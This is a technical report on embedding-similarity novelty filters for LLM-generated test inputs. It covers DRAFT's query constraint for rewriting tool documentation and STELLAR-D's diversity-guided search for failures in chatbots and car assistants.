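# Embedding-Similarity Novelty Filters for LLM-Generated Test Queries

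## How a novelty filter works and what it is meant to achieve

Developers often use a language model, called the generator, to write test inputs for software, such as customer questions for a chatbot, requests for a tool, or exam questions for another model. The software that receives these inputs is the system under test. A generator can easily produce thousands of inputs, but many of them are nearly the same. An embedding-similarity novelty filter is one way to remove these near-duplicates. It converts each candidate (a new input that has not yet been accepted) into a list of numbers called an embedding, compares that embedding with those of earlier inputs, and rejects the candidate if it is too similar to any of them. Testers hope that the remaining inputs will exercise more of what the system can do, including how it handles edge cases, which are unusual but possible inputs that may make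 it behave differently from normal.

### How much generators repeat themselves

Lingo and Chhajer (2026), in *Dynamic Context Evolution for Scalable Synthetic Data Generation*, asked OpenAI's gpt-5-mini for 200 batches of five exam questions in introductory biology and computer science, clearing the conversation after each batch. Of the questions in the last 50 batches, 34% were near-copies of questions in the first 50. The same procedure gave 8.4% for creative writing prompts and 4% for packaging ideas, so the rate depends heavily on the subject. Each figure comes from a single run.

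Using several generators does not eliminate repeated questions. In *Agents-as-Peers* (Margalit, Avram and colleagues, 2026), twelve models from nine companies wrote 35 questions each. One of the researchers reviewed all 420 by hand and counted 346 distinct tasks. Eleven questions appeared word for word in the output of two to six models each. Redundancy reached 38% in reasoning and logic but only 2% in creative questions. The total combines repeats within a model with repeats across models, so the rate for any single generator can't be calculated from it.

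Raising the sampling temperature, a setting that evens out the odds among possible next words, can still leave a model's answers very similar. Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, collected 50 answers from each of 25 models to each of 100 open-ended requests. At temperature 1.0, a model's answers to the same request had an average similarity above 0.8, out of a maximum of 1, in 79% of cases. At temperature 2.0, with a sampling rule meant to encourage diversity, 61.2% of answer pairs still scored above 0.8.

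Those numbers overstate how similar the ideas are. In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) took answers from the same project and paired those that gave different ideas in reply to the same prompt. These pairs had a median similarity of 0.70 to 0.72, and 20% to 32% of them exceeded 0.8. Much of the measured similarity therefore comes from answering the same prompt, but not all of it, because the original same-prompt pairs exceeded 0.8 two to three times as often.

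Neither of those studies looked at test inputs, but *VOYAGER* (Amballa, Saidutta and colleagues, 2025) came closer by having GPT-4o mini write 500 grade-school mathematics questions. The set's Vendi score, which estimates how many effectively distinct items a collection holds, was about 3.0 at default settings and 3.6 at temperature 2.0.

There is a mathematical reason to expect little from raising the temperature. If a model gives output *y* the probability q(y), temperature T makes the new probability proportional to q(y)^(1/T). *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) proves that this operation never adds an output the model could not already produce and never changes how the outputs rank by probability. Raising the temperature only moves probability from common outputs to rare ones. The proof applies temperature to whole outputs, whereas ordinary sampling applies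 it word by word, so the result holds only approximately in practice. Text also tends to become incoherent as the temperature rises, and that may be the first limit reached.

Another fix is to show the generator what it has already written and tell it not to repeat itself. *Fine-Grained Benchmark Generation for Comprehensive Evaluation of Foundation Models* (Islam, Baghbanzadeh et al., 2026) used this approach with Gemini 3.1 Pro, which wrote exam questions from textbook chapters. Each prompt included every question already accepted from that chapter and an instruction to avoid even questions that a student could solve by the same mental steps. A similarity filter with a threshold of 0.90 still removed 151 of about 2,000 finished questions, 104 of them in corporate finance. The paper reports no run without the instruction, so it is unknown how many copies the instruction prevented.

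Amballa and colleagues did make that comparison, with mixed results. Showing GPT-4o mini a window of its earlier output raised the Vendi score for single sentences about sports from 3.0 to 6.0. The score barely changed for mathematics questions and fell from 3.0 to 2.3 for poems. The mathematics questions also shared more words with one another. Deng, Brucks and Toubia (2026), in *A Cognitive Framework for Idea Diversity in Large Language Models*, offer an explanation, which they call fixation. A model produces each word based on all the text before it, so an early idea for a fitness gadget with progress tracking makes later ideas more likely to include progress tracking. However, Zhang, Diddee and colleagues (2025), in *NoveltyBench*, tested 20 models and found that regenerating with earlier answers in view can increase diversity. Showing the generator its history is probably worth trying,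 but it doesn't guarantee that the next candidate is new, which is what a filter checks.

### The basic loop

An embedding is a list of numbers that represents a text. A model called an encoder produces it, in such a way that related texts tend to get similar lists. In a teaching example from Aalto University's *Embeddings and Similarity*, a question about where to keep API keys scores 0.86 against the advice "Never commit private credentials to a public repository", with which it has hardly a word in common, and 0.22 against a note about snapshot tests. (The scores are illustrative.)

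The score is the cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between the two lists when one treats them as arrows from the origin:

cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (‖a‖ ‖b‖)

The numerator multiplies the two vectors entry by entry and adds up the results. Dividing by the product of their lengths makes the result depend only on direction. A value of 1 means the vectors point in the same direction, and 0 means they are perpendicular.

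The filter also needs an archive of earlier inputs and a threshold, the similarity above which it rejects a candidate. The loop runs as follows.

1. The generator writes a candidate.
2. The encoder turns the candidate into an embedding.
3. The filter computes the cosine similarity between that embedding and every embedding in the archive, and keeps the largest value.
4. If the largest value exceeds the threshold, the filter rejects the candidate. Otherwise the candidate enters the archive and goes on to the system under test.
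5. After a rejection the generator tries again, which costs at least one more call to the model.

The filter rejects candidate c when max cos(c, a) > τ, where τ is the threshold and the maximum is over all a in the archive A. The acceptance rate is the share of candidates that pass.

Real embeddings are long (the encoder that Lingo and Chhajer used produces 1,536 numbers per text), but two numbers are enough to see the mechanism. Suppose the archive holds (1, 0) and (0.8, 0.6), the threshold is 0.9, and the candidate is (0.6, 0.8). All three arrows have length 1, so the cosine is just the top of the fraction:

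- against (1, 0): 0.6 × 1 + 0.8 × 0 = 0.6
- against (0.8, 0.6): 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.96

The larger value, 0.96, exceeds 0.9, so the filter rejects the candidate. One close neighbour is enough for rejection. If the filter had used the average similarity, 0.78, the candidate would have passed even though it is nearly a copy of the second entry.

The result also depends on the order in which inputs arrive. If (0.6, 0.8) had arrived when the archive held only (1, 0), it would have scored 0.6 and been accepted, and (0.8, 0.6) would then have been rejected. The filter keeps whichever of two similar inputs came first, even if the second is better. The archive can also fill up. A threshold of 0.9 corresponds to an angle of about 26 degrees, so in two dimensions the archive can hold at most thirteen vectors before every further candidate is too close to one of them. Embeddings with 1,536 numbers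 allow vastly more in principle, but a generator that keeps returning to the same topics uses little of that room.

Implementations differ in when the filter runs. Lingo and Chhajer's generator writes five candidates at a time, and the filter discards any candidate with a similarity of 0.85 or more to any item in the archive. Islam and colleagues ran their filter only after the generator had finished a chapter, and they embedded each question together with its correct answer. A threshold such as 0.85 or 0.90 is meaningful only for a given encoder and kind of text.

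With the filter on, Lingo and Chhajer found no late questions that nearly copied early ones. This result was almost guaranteed, because they counted near-copies with the same encoder and threshold that the filter had used to remove them. They repeated the count on the packaging ideas with an independent encoder and again found none. But under that encoder the near-copy rate was only 0.8% even without the filter, compared with 4% under the original encoder, so the second count could show only a small improvement from the filter.

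### Wording, meaning and behaviour

A tester who asks for more variety may want varied wording, varied meaning or varied behaviour from the system under test. Varied wording means the same request written differently, such as in slang, with typing errors or at great length. Varied meaning means requests for different things. Varied behaviour means that the inputs send the system down different code paths, produce different outcomes or make it fail in different ways. The behavioural coverage of a set of inputs is the number of distinct behaviours it triggers.

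A novelty filter acts only on what the encoder captures of the text, which is a blend of wording and meaning. Deng and colleagues give two examples of how this blend can mislead. Two people both suggested eating more fruit, but one also mentioned vegetables and the other listed particular fruits, and their suggestions had a similarity of only 0.37. A language model's ideas for a smart kettlebell and a smart jump rope scored 0.71, largely because both descriptions mentioned sensors, tracking and a companion app. A filter with a threshold of 0.7 would keep both fruit suggestions and reject the second product idea. This is a particular problem when filtering machine-written tests, because a generator's uniform style raises the similarity between queries for different things. Schaeffer and colleagues likewise found that cosine similarity only modestly predicts whether two answers express the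 same idea.

Embedding similarity is only an indirect measure of which behaviours the tests cover. *From What to How* (2026) examines acceptance tests (which check software against its requirements) written by the model DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B. The tests repeatedly covered the states CONFIRMED and CANCELED but consistently missed PENDING. A filter might well remove the repeats. But a test for PENDING could differ from a test for CONFIRMED by a single word, so a filter strict enough to catch reworded copies might also reject the missing test if the generator wrote it.

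Measuring the behaviour of tests requires running them. *LLM-Based Robustness Testing of Microservice Applications* (2026) does this for two applications built from many small services. It records which failure modes each model's tests triggered and measures the overlap between models as Jaccard similarity (the number of failure modes in common divided by the number in either set). Under a tightly structured prompt, the overlap was 1.00 in both applications, meaning that every model triggered the same failure modes. Under the Self-Refine strategy, the overlap in one application was 0.00, but one of the three models had triggered no failures, so low overlap does not imply high coverage. More usefully for anyone designing a generator, changing the prompt and keeping the model gave about half as much overlap as changing the model and keeping the prompt.

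### Where the idea comes from

Software testers were spreading out their inputs well before language models wrote them. In *Adaptive Random Testing*, Chen, Leung and Mak (2005) proposed distributing test cases evenly across the space of possible inputs instead of choosing them purely at random. They reasoned that inputs that cause failures often lie close together. If a test passes, similar inputs will probably pass too, so a test farther away is more likely to find a failure. This argument applies only to what they called non-point failure patterns. It gives no reason to expect an advantage when a single isolated input causes the failure, as happens with some edge cases.

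A blog tutorial by khaledea, *Testing Tool-Calling LLMs with Adaptive Random Inputs*, demonstrates adaptive random testing on a model that reads log lines and must call the right diagnostic tool. A script draws ten random log lines, measures each one's distance to its nearest earlier test, and runs the line with the largest distance. Distance here is edit distance, the number of single-character changes that turn one string into another. A novelty filter also compares each candidate with its nearest earlier test, but it uses similarity instead of distance. Adaptive random testing always runs the best candidate, however close it is to an earlier test, whereas a filter sets a minimum gap and may reject every candidate.

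The tutorial also shows that textual distance can have little to do with behaviour. A tag at the start of each line, such as AUTH or BILL, determines which tool is correct. Swapping AUTH for BILL changes only four letters, so the edit distance is small, but the correct tool changes.

Yoon, Feldt and Yoo (2025), in *Adaptive Testing for LLM-Based Applications*, applied the method to prompt templates, which are fixed instructions with slots for varying input. They chose tests from an existing pool rather than generating new ones. Over 46 templates, their best-performing distance, based on how well two texts compress together, improved a standard score for finding failures early by an average of 7.24% over random order. They also tried comparing candidates only with earlier tests that had passed, because several similar failures can show a developer what is wrong with a prompt. The basic loop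 above also compares candidates with failing inputs, so once a failing input is in the archive, the filter pushes the generator away from it.

The other precursor is novelty search, which Joel Lehman and Kenneth Stanley introduced in 2008 and developed in *Abandoning Objectives* (2011). It is a form of evolutionary computation, in which a program repeatedly varies and selects candidate solutions. Lehman and Stanley selected for difference instead of progress towards a goal, scoring each solution by its average distance to its nearest neighbours in the current population and an archive of past solutions. In their maze experiments, they measured the distance between the places where simulated robots ended up, not between the programs that drove them. Novelty search therefore has to run every candidate before scoring it. A text filter avoids those runs by comparing the inputs themselves, so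 it can reject a candidate without any evidence of how the system under test would have responded.

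## DRAFT: exploring a tool in order to rewrite its documentation

DRAFT applies the basic loop on a small scale. It improves the instructions a language model reads before using a software tool, such as a film database, by trying the tool and revising the text based on the results. A novelty filter keeps the trial queries from repeating one another. Qu, Dai and colleagues (2025) presented the method in *From Exploration to Mastery* at ICLR, a machine-learning conference.

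Programmers usually write tool documentation for other programmers, and some of it is too sparse to help even them. Qu and colleagues found an image tool with an empty description and a tool named "il" whose entire description was "Turkish plates. 1 to 81". A model has to guess from this that the tool takes the number on a Turkish licence plate and returns a place. DRAFT's version lists the outputs as the city, district, neighbourhood and postal code.

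### One round of exploration

In the main experiments, GPT-4o did all the exploring and rewriting, using three prompts that Qu and colleagues call the Explorer, the Analyzer and the Rewriter.

1. The Explorer reads the current documentation, the earlier queries and their results, and a suggestion left over from the previous round. It writes a request that a user might make, together with the parameters the tool needs.
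2. The novelty filter compares the request with the earlier ones. If it is too similar to any of them, the Explorer has to write another.
3. The Explorer calls the tool with the parameters and records the response.
4. The Analyzer checks the documentation against the response and proposes changes. Its prompt asks whether the text matches what the tool returned, whether it leaves anything out and whether it contains anything irrelevant.
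5. The Rewriter produces a new version of the documentation and suggests where to explore next.

In the paper's notation, slightly simplified, round *i* is

e_i = Explorer(t_{i−1}, d_{i−1}, H_i)

s_i = Analyzer(t_{i−1}, e_i, r_i, T_i)

(d_i, t_i) = Rewriter(t_{i−1}, e_i, r_i, s_i, T_i)

In these equations, t is the documentation, d the suggested direction, e the query with its parameters, r the tool's response and s the Analyzer's proposals. H_i holds the earlier queries and responses, and T_i the earlier versions of the documentation. Only the Explorer receives the earlier trials. The Analyzer and the Rewriter receive the latest trial and the earlier versions of the documentation, which matters in the published example below.

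The process runs for at most five rounds per tool and ends sooner if the text has stopped changing. DRAFT averages the cosine similarity of the last two versions' embeddings with their BLEU score, which measures their overlap in short word sequences, and stops when the average exceeds 0.75. For example, if two versions have a cosine similarity of 0.96, a BLEU score above 0.54 ends the process.

Anything that happens in a trial can end up in the documentation, including accidents. DRAFT's description of a QR-code generator warns of connection timeouts and recommends retrying, presumably because the tool timed out during exploration. The Rewriter has at most five trial queries to work from, so the choice of queries matters a good deal.

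### The constraint on similar queries

In this report's terms, the Explorer is the generator, the tool is the system under test, and the archive consists of the queries already accepted for that tool. DRAFT accepts a new query only if its highest cosine similarity to the earlier ones is below 0.9. The encoder is OpenAI's text-embedding-ada-002, and how strict 0.9 is depends on how that encoder spreads its scores. Each query is compared with all the earlier ones, so a tool that goes through all five rounds needs 0 + 1 + 2 + 3 + 4 = 10 comparisons, not counting retries. These comparisons take almost no computation. Most of it goes to the model, which is called fifteen times over five rounds even if every query passes at the first attempt.

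When a query is rejected, the Explorer discards it, uses self-reflection to consider why it overlapped with an earlier one, and writes a new query about a different aspect of the tool. This repeats until a query passes, and the published algorithm sets no limit on the number of attempts. The paper includes the full prompts for all three roles but none for the reflection, and the algorithm's only instruction after a rejection is to generate a new query. Anyone reproducing this step from the paper would have to write the reflection prompt themselves.

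The filter embeds only the text of the query. Qu and colleagues want diverse queries because tools have complicated parameter ranges and combinations, so this is an odd choice. The Explorer's prompt does ask for parameter values to appear in the query, so the embedding usually reflects them to some extent. But an ID number is a small part of a sentence, so the filter may reject a query whose new ID would have produced a different response. It may also accept two differently worded queries that produce the same call.

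DRAFT also encourages variety through the Explorer's prompt, which lists the queries already tried, includes the instruction "Avoid synthesizing queries that are too close to the existing ones", and passes on the Rewriter's suggestion for the next trial. An earlier method, simulated trial and error, from *LLMs in the Imaginarium* (2024), relied mainly on this kind of memory. In that method, the model explores each new tool within a fixed budget. A short-term memory holds the full record of recent trials so that the next one can go deeper, and a long-term memory accumulates successes and failures across episodes. DRAFT keeps the memory and adds a numerical check that applies even if the Explorer doesn't follow the prompt's instruction.

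### What happened without the constraint

Qu and colleagues tested the similarity constraint with an ablation. They ran DRAFT without it, accepting every query the Explorer wrote, and measured how well models used the tools with the resulting documentation.

Two of DRAFT's three sets of tasks come from RestBench, which *RestGPT* (2023) introduced. One set has 100 test tasks for 54 tools of the film database TMDB, and the other has 57 for 40 tools of the music service Spotify. Six experts in natural language processing wrote the requests and recorded which tools to call in which order, and two more checked their work. One request is for a playlist of three Mariah Carey songs. The solution is to search for the songs, look up the user's account, create the playlist and add the tracks. The third set is a difficult subset of ToolBench in which each request needs several tools from different categories.

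The main measure is the correct path rate, the percentage of tasks in which a model's calls include the experts' calls in the right order, even with other calls in between. The table shows the rate with the constraint before the arrow and without it after the arrow.

| Model using the tools | TMDB | Spotify | ToolBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 62 → 60 | 43.85 → 42.10 | 47 → 42 |
| Llama-3-70B | 86 → 84 | 66.66 → 63.15 | 53 → 48 |
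| GPT-4o | 88 → 84 | 70.17 → 64.91 | 51 → 44 |

The rate fell in all nine settings, by 1.75 to 7 percentage points. A second measure, in which a ChatGPT-based judge compares each result with a standard method's, also fell in all nine, by 1 to 10.53 points.

Some of these differences amount to very few tasks. The Spotify percentages match a test set of 57 tasks, where 43.85% is 25 tasks and 42.10% is 24, so the smallest drop in the table is a single task. Llama-3-70B lost two Spotify tasks and GPT-4o lost three. On TMDB, where one task is one percentage point, the models lost two, two and four tasks. ToolBench is the only benchmark where every model lost at least 5 points.

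The nine drops out of nine are weaker evidence than they look, because the results are not independent. If they were, and the constraint had no effect, all nine would be drops only once in 512 tries. But the scores for full DRAFT in the ablation are the same as in the main experiments, for which GPT-4o had rewritten the documentation, so the three models were probably given the same texts. If so, there are only three pairs of texts to compare, one for each set of tasks. If luck in the rewriting alone decided which text in each pair was better, the text written with the constraint would be better in all three pairs one time in eight.

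Repeating the whole procedure would show how much is luck, but Qu and colleagues report no repeated runs. They also report no results for any threshold other than 0.9, so it is unknown whether 0.85 or 0.95 would have done better. *AT-AT* (Ravichandran, Tripathi and colleagues, 2026) gives some idea of the noise to expect. It compared several automatic methods for improving tools on a customer-service benchmark, with 30 trials of every task. One method returned the tools for the retail tasks unchanged, and they still scored 0.92 points below the originals. With fewer trials per task, chance differences would normally be larger. Ravichandran and colleagues also warn that running the same optimizer twice may produce different edits, and their 30 trials do not capture that variation.

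The share of DRAFT's benefit that comes from the constraint depends on the baseline. With ReAct, a common procedure in which a model alternates between reasoning and calling tools, GPT-4o scored 71% on TMDB, 28.07% on Spotify and 37% on ToolBench. Relative to these scores, removing the constraint reduced DRAFT's gain by about a quarter on TMDB, an eighth on Spotify and half on ToolBench. DFSDT, a procedure that can abandon a failed series of actions and try another, is a stronger baseline. On Spotify, GPT-4o scored 64.91% with DFSDT and Llama-3-70B scored 63.15%, the same as each model scored using DRAFT without the constraint. Relative to DFSDT, the constraint therefore accounts for DRAFT's whole gain on Spotify for both models, though that gain is only three tasks for GPT-4o and two for Llama-3-70B.

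The ablation also can't separate the filter from the reflection that follows a rejection, because without a filter there are no rejections to reflect on. Perhaps a plain retry would have worked just as well. Qu and colleagues' explanation is that without the constraint the queries become so alike that several rounds are worth little more than one. That is plausible, and they could have checked it by comparing the queries from the two versions or counting the different responses that the tools gave, but they report neither.

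The constraint may also affect the scores through the stopping rule. Repetitive queries should lead to smaller revisions, and small revisions trigger the rule, so DRAFT without the constraint may have stopped after fewer rounds. Some of the loss could come from that. The paper doesn't give the number of rounds for either version.

### Better tool use is not the same as wider coverage

Qu and colleagues describe the constraint as a way of investigating "a broader range of tool functionalities and edge cases". The ablation tests whether models later call the right tools for requests written by other people. *RestGPT* describes the RestBench requests as typical of what users frequently ask. A query that revealed a strange response to an empty list might improve the documentation without changing any scores on such a test.

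The correct path rate is also insensitive to much of what edge cases reveal. It measures whether a model calls the right tools in the right order, so a path can be correct even if the calls fail. *RestGPT* reports that, in its original experiments, a system found the correct path for 79% of the TMDB tasks but completed only 75%. If exploration reveals that a tool rejects dates before 1900, for example, documenting this would help a model send a valid date, but the model may well have chosen the right tool anyway.

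More exploration does not reliably raise the score. When Qu and colleagues varied the number of rounds, performance generally rose at first and then fell. They also ran DRAFT without its early-stopping rule, so that every tool went through all five rounds. This hurt performance more than removing the similarity constraint did in eight of the nine settings. GPT-4o's correct path rate on TMDB, for example, dropped from 88% to 80% without early stopping. The exception was GPT-4o on ToolBench, which scored 46% without early stopping and 44% without the constraint. They attribute the decline to redundant text added in later rounds. If so, a fifth query could expose a new behaviour and still lower the score, because describing that behaviour makes the documentation longer. A rise or fall in the score is therefore weak evidence of how many behaviours the queries reached.

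In DRAFT's human evaluation, three doctoral students compared original and rewritten documentation for 50 sampled cases, with completeness as one criterion. They preferred the rewritten version in 68% of comparisons on ToolBench and the original in 4%. On RestBench, where the original documentation was better to begin with, the figures were 40% and 16%. The students did not compare documentation written with and without the filter, so their preferences support DRAFT as a whole but not the filter in particular.

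### Five rounds with one tool

The paper includes one complete run, for a TMDB tool that takes a person's ID and returns that person's television credits. The tool's original description is two sentences long and leaves out the ID requirement.

| Round | What the query asks for | ID in the call | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | TV shows of the actor John Doe | none | error 6, invalid ID |
| 2 | TV shows of the actress Jane Smith | none | error 6, invalid ID |
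| 3 | TV credits of person 12345 | 12345 | one crew credit, no cast credits |
| 4 | TV credits of person 99999, and any crew roles | 99999 | error 34, not found |
| 5 | TV credits of person 24680, and whether they include both cast and crew | 24680 | one crew credit, no cast credits |

In the first two rounds, the Explorer left the ID placeholder in the web address unfilled, so the tool received the same call twice. The prompt may have contributed, because it tells the Explorer to use default values from the documentation when it does not know a valid ID, and this documentation gave no defaults. The two queries name different people and share few words, but a filter that also compared the calls would have caught the repetition immediately.

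The last two queries show the reverse. Both begin with the same thirteen words before the ID number and then ask about crew roles, but one returned an error and the other a record. A human reader would find them the most similar pair in the run, and a stricter threshold might well have rejected the fifth query. The five queries produced three kinds of response.

Qu and colleagues use this run to argue that without the constraint, the system might keep meeting similar situations and never find a valid ID. But the constraint was in place during the run, and the second round still met the same situation as the first. Before round 3, the Rewriter's suggestion changed to recommend trying a known valid ID, and the Explorer's next query contained a number. That change alone could explain the improvement. The paper gives neither the similarity scores nor any rejected queries, so readers can't tell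 whether the filter ever rejected one.

After the second, third and fifth rounds, the Rewriter suggested looking for a person who exists in the database but has no television credits. The Explorer never tried this edge case, and it probably could have done so only by luck. It would need the ID of such a person, but its prompt steers it towards queries that take a single call, and this tool cannot search for people by number of credits. A novelty filter can reject a query that resembles an earlier one, but it cannot supply the missing ID.

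The cast list has a similar gap. Both successful calls returned people with a single crew credit each, a director of one episode of *Knight Rider* and a sound recordist on *Jesus of Nazareth*. No call returned a cast credit, although most users would ask about acting and the first query concerned an actor. The rewritten documentation nevertheless describes both cast and crew credits.

The documentation was wrong even about some cases that the Explorer did reach. After the error in round 4, the Rewriter added that the response includes a "success" flag, which was true of the errors but not of the successful response in round 3. After the successful response in round 5, it wrote that there is no such flag, which is wrong for errors. Each version generalizes from the latest response, probably because the Rewriter receives only the latest trial. Varied queries are therefore not enough if the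 rewriting step does not use the results of earlier queries.

The final text for this tool, printed elsewhere in the paper, is the version from round 3. The stopping rule apparently ended the real process there, and rounds 4 and 5 show how the documentation grows when the process continues. If so, the published documentation is based on two instances of the same error and one success, and the filter made three comparisons in total.

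### Later systems

Researchers at Baidu, the Chinese search company, co-wrote DRAFT, and a Baidu design for AI-assisted search adopted the method almost unchanged. The design, described in *Towards AI Search Paradigm* (2025), divides the work among several models. One of them, the Planner, breaks a question into steps and picks a tool for each, so it needs accurate tool descriptions. DRAFT produces these, with the same limit on a query's maximum similarity to earlier queries and the same reflection after a rejection. The paper's account of the method gives neither the threshold nor the encoder, and it includes no measurements to support its claim that the strategy leads the Explorer to "less typical and edge-case scenarios".

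That design also uses the descriptions to group tools with similar functions. A language model condenses each description into a short statement of what the tool does, an encoder embeds the statement, and a clustering algorithm forms the groups. When a tool fails, the system can replace it with another from its group. If gaps in exploration leave omissions in the documentation, a tool could end up in the wrong group, and the system could then choose an unsuitable replacement.

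Other researchers have moved away from invented queries. Hallinan, Venkatesh and colleagues (2026), in *OpaqueToolsBench*, object that DRAFT and similar methods rely on "isolated unit testing", trying one tool at a time outside any real task, and so miss behaviour that depends on a sequence of calls. In their chess environment, for example, a model has to choose among several engines, each strong in a different phase of the game, and a single suggested move reveals little about which phase that is.

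In ToolObserver, the method developed by Hallinan and colleagues, one model attempts complete tasks using the current documentation, and a second model revises the documentation from records of those attempts. Variety comes from the range of training tasks and random sampling of the model's output, with no similarity filter. With GPT-5, the share of moves for which the model picked the best engine rose from 23.5% to 40.1%. A rival method that explores tools one by one reached 35.8%. Hallinan and colleagues did not test DRAFT itself, so their results are relevant to its general approach but do not show whether a similarity constraint would have helped the rival method.

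ToolObserver has its own weakness with edge cases. When it has many training tasks, it splits the records into batches, drafts a description from each, and keeps only the rules that recur across several batches. This helps keep false conclusions from a single odd run out of the documentation, but it may also discard a real behaviour that appeared only once.

*DocsChisel* (2026) also starts from existing tasks rather than generated queries. It collects records of failed attempts, has a language model add, remove or clarify individual fields in the documentation, and reruns the agent. It then scores the candidate versions on a separate validation set and keeps the best, whereas DRAFT keeps whatever version it has when it stops. This selection step gives some protection against the decline that Qu and colleagues saw in later rounds.

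AT-AT, the method that Ravichandran and colleagues developed at Netflix, improves tools without running them. A coding agent searches logs of past use for recurring failures, then edits the tool descriptions and, where it has permission, the tools' code. In one airline task, a customer demanded a refund, claiming to have booked the flight ten hours earlier. After the agent edited the code, the tool returned the booking's actual age, about 13 days, and the model refused the refund. When the agent edited only the descriptions, the model saw the booking date but accepted the customer's claim. DRAFT could not make the code repair because it changes only the documentation.

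The Netflix team also included DRAFT in its comparison. On telecom tasks, the completion rate fell from 29.50% with the original tools to 25.58% with DRAFT's descriptions, a larger drop than chance variation between trials would explain (p = 0.0026). The changes on airline and retail tasks were not statistically significant. Because the experiment used logs collected in advance, Ravichandran and colleagues left out DRAFT's first stage, the Explorer, and applied the Analyzer and the Rewriter to the logs once. The result suggests caution about rewriting documentation from a fixed set of records, but the experiment did not test whether novel queries help, since it used no new queries and no filter.

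## STELLAR-D: searching for varied failures in chatbots and car assistants

Sorokin, Vasilev and colleagues (2026) built STELLAR-D to find inputs that make chatbots and car assistants fail in varied ways, as they describe in *Diversity-Guided Search-Based Testing of Large Language Model Applications*. A search algorithm chooses the subject and style of each test, and a language model only puts that choice into words. DRAFT instead has the language model generate each query, then checks whether the query is too familiar. Three of the four STELLAR-D researchers work at BMW, which also supplied two of the systems they tested.

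STELLAR-D extends STELLAR, which the same team designed to find as many failures as possible. Sorokin, Vasilev and colleagues (2026) reported in *STELLAR* that it found about 2.5 times as many failures as the methods they compared it with. But its searches concentrated on the kinds of request that failed most often. Both versions contain a novelty filter much like the basic loop.

### From features to a test

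STELLAR-D describes each test by a set of features. Content features specify what the user wants, such as a type of venue, a cuisine and a minimum rating. Style features set how polite, slangy and direct the request is. Perturbation features alter the sentence by dropping words, adding fillers such as "uh", or swapping in words that sound alike, which imitates speech recognition errors. The navigation task has 13 features and 11,664,000 possible combinations.

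A run starts with 20 random combinations. Rules fix combinations that make no sense, such as a cuisine for a car repair shop. The generator then writes each combination as a request, guided by a few examples. For a bar with Italian food, a rating of 4, a polite tone and no perturbation, it wrote "Could you find me please an Italian bar, rated 4". The system under test answers, and the program scores the answer.

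The search breeds new tests from those that drew poor answers. Crossover swaps features between two tests. For example, swapping the cuisines of an Italian restaurant rated 4 and a German bar rated 5 gives a German restaurant rated 4 and an Italian bar rated 5. Mutation changes individual features at random, so a restaurant may become a bakery. The search keeps writing, running, scoring and breeding tests until time runs out.

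This arrangement reduces the effect of the generator's biases. Without it, a language model may repeatedly write requests for Italian restaurants, but here a random draw can select a Turkish bakery instead. Repetition can still arise because the generator may write nearly the same sentence for two combinations, and because tests bred from successful ones resemble them.

### Three uses of embedding distance

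STELLAR-D uses embedding distance to reject duplicates. It also uses embedding distance, without rejecting anything, to decide which failures enter an archive and to reward tests that lie far from that archive.

To find duplicates, the program embeds the written requests with the encoder all-MiniLM-L6-v2. It removes any request whose cosine similarity to another exceeds 0.8, then applies mutation and crossover again to get a replacement. Unlike DRAFT, it does not have a language model reflect on what went wrong. The paper describes removing tests from the current population of 20 and does not mention comparing them with every earlier test. If the filter checks only the current population, a request that dropped out several generations ago can return.

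Sorokin and colleagues justify the threshold of 0.8 by citing prior work. The work cited is LlamaIndex's *Embedding Similarity Evaluator*, a software guide in which 0.8 is the default pass mark for comparing a chatbot's answer with a reference answer. The guide is not about duplicates, and in one of its examples "The sky is yellow" and "The sky is blue" score 0.92. Requests to open and to close the same window might score as high, in which case the filter would drop one.

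The archive holds only failures, and a new one enters if its distance from every archived failure exceeds 0.2. If distance means one minus cosine similarity, the usual convention, this is the same cutoff as a similarity of 0.8. The effect is different, though, because a failure too close to the archive has already run and still counts in the results, even though it isn't stored. Sorokin and colleagues tried values between 0 and 1 and chose 0.2 because it gave more failures and more variety.

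The archive matters because STELLAR-D rewards distance from it. For a test x and an archive A, the reward is

D(x) = min dist(x, a), with the minimum over all a in A.

The search uses NSGA-II, a standard evolutionary algorithm for problems with several objectives, to maximize this distance while also seeking poor answers. One test dominates another if it is at least as good on every objective and better on at least one. When choosing which tests to keep, the algorithm starts with those that no other test dominates.

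Suppose three safety tests produce answers scored 0.2, 0.4 and 0.5, where lower means less safe, and their distances from the archive are 0.30, 0.25 and 0.60. The test scored 0.2 dominates the one scored 0.4 because its answer is less safe and it is farther from the archive. It does not dominate the test scored 0.5, which is even farther away. So the search can keep a test that is close to known failures if the answer is unsafe enough, whereas a novelty filter would reject that test regardless of the answer.

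STELLAR-D also replaces some of the weakest tests in each generation with new random ones, a step called repopulation. The archive, the distance objective and repopulation come from DeepJanus, a method for testing deep-learning systems. *Model-based Exploration of the Frontier of Behaviours for Deep Learning System Testing* (2020) introduced the archive to keep the search from revisiting the same areas and repopulation to get it moving again when it stagnates.

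A greedy variant, STELLAR-DS, draws a batch of random candidates for each test it replaces and inserts the one farthest from the archive. Adaptive random testing uses the same rule but measures distance from all earlier tests instead of from known failures. The paper's table of settings omits the batch size and the number of tests replaced, so anyone repeating the experiment would need the team's published code.

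### The systems and what counts as a failure

Sorokin and colleagues tested five systems:

- SafeQA is a language model on its own, which receives requests for harmful content. Six models took this role.
- NaviQA-I and NaviQA-II recommend places to drive to. The first is open-source and the second is BMW's.
- CarQA-I and CarQA-II control windows, lights, heating and other car functions. Again the first is open-source and the second is a BMW prototype.

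The navigation and car systems each ran with three models, which makes 18 configurations of system and model. Every method had two hours per run and six runs per configuration.

The comparison included STELLAR, random sampling of features, and T-wise, which picks tests to cover combinations of four features. On SafeQA it also included ASTRAL, an earlier safety-testing tool that works through a grid of feature combinations. Random sampling is a strong baseline for variety because it spreads features across the whole space from the start.

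GPT-4o-mini judged the safety of SafeQA's answers. For the other systems, a test failed if either of two scores fell below 0.75. The first score measures whether the returned places or the final state of the car matched the request. The second, assigned by GPT-4o-mini, rates the quality of the reply. For navigation, its weights are 0.55 for relevance, 0.30 for directness and 0.15 for a useful follow-up. A relevant reply with a good follow-up but far too many words would score 0.70 and count as a failure, so the failures differ a lot in seriousness.

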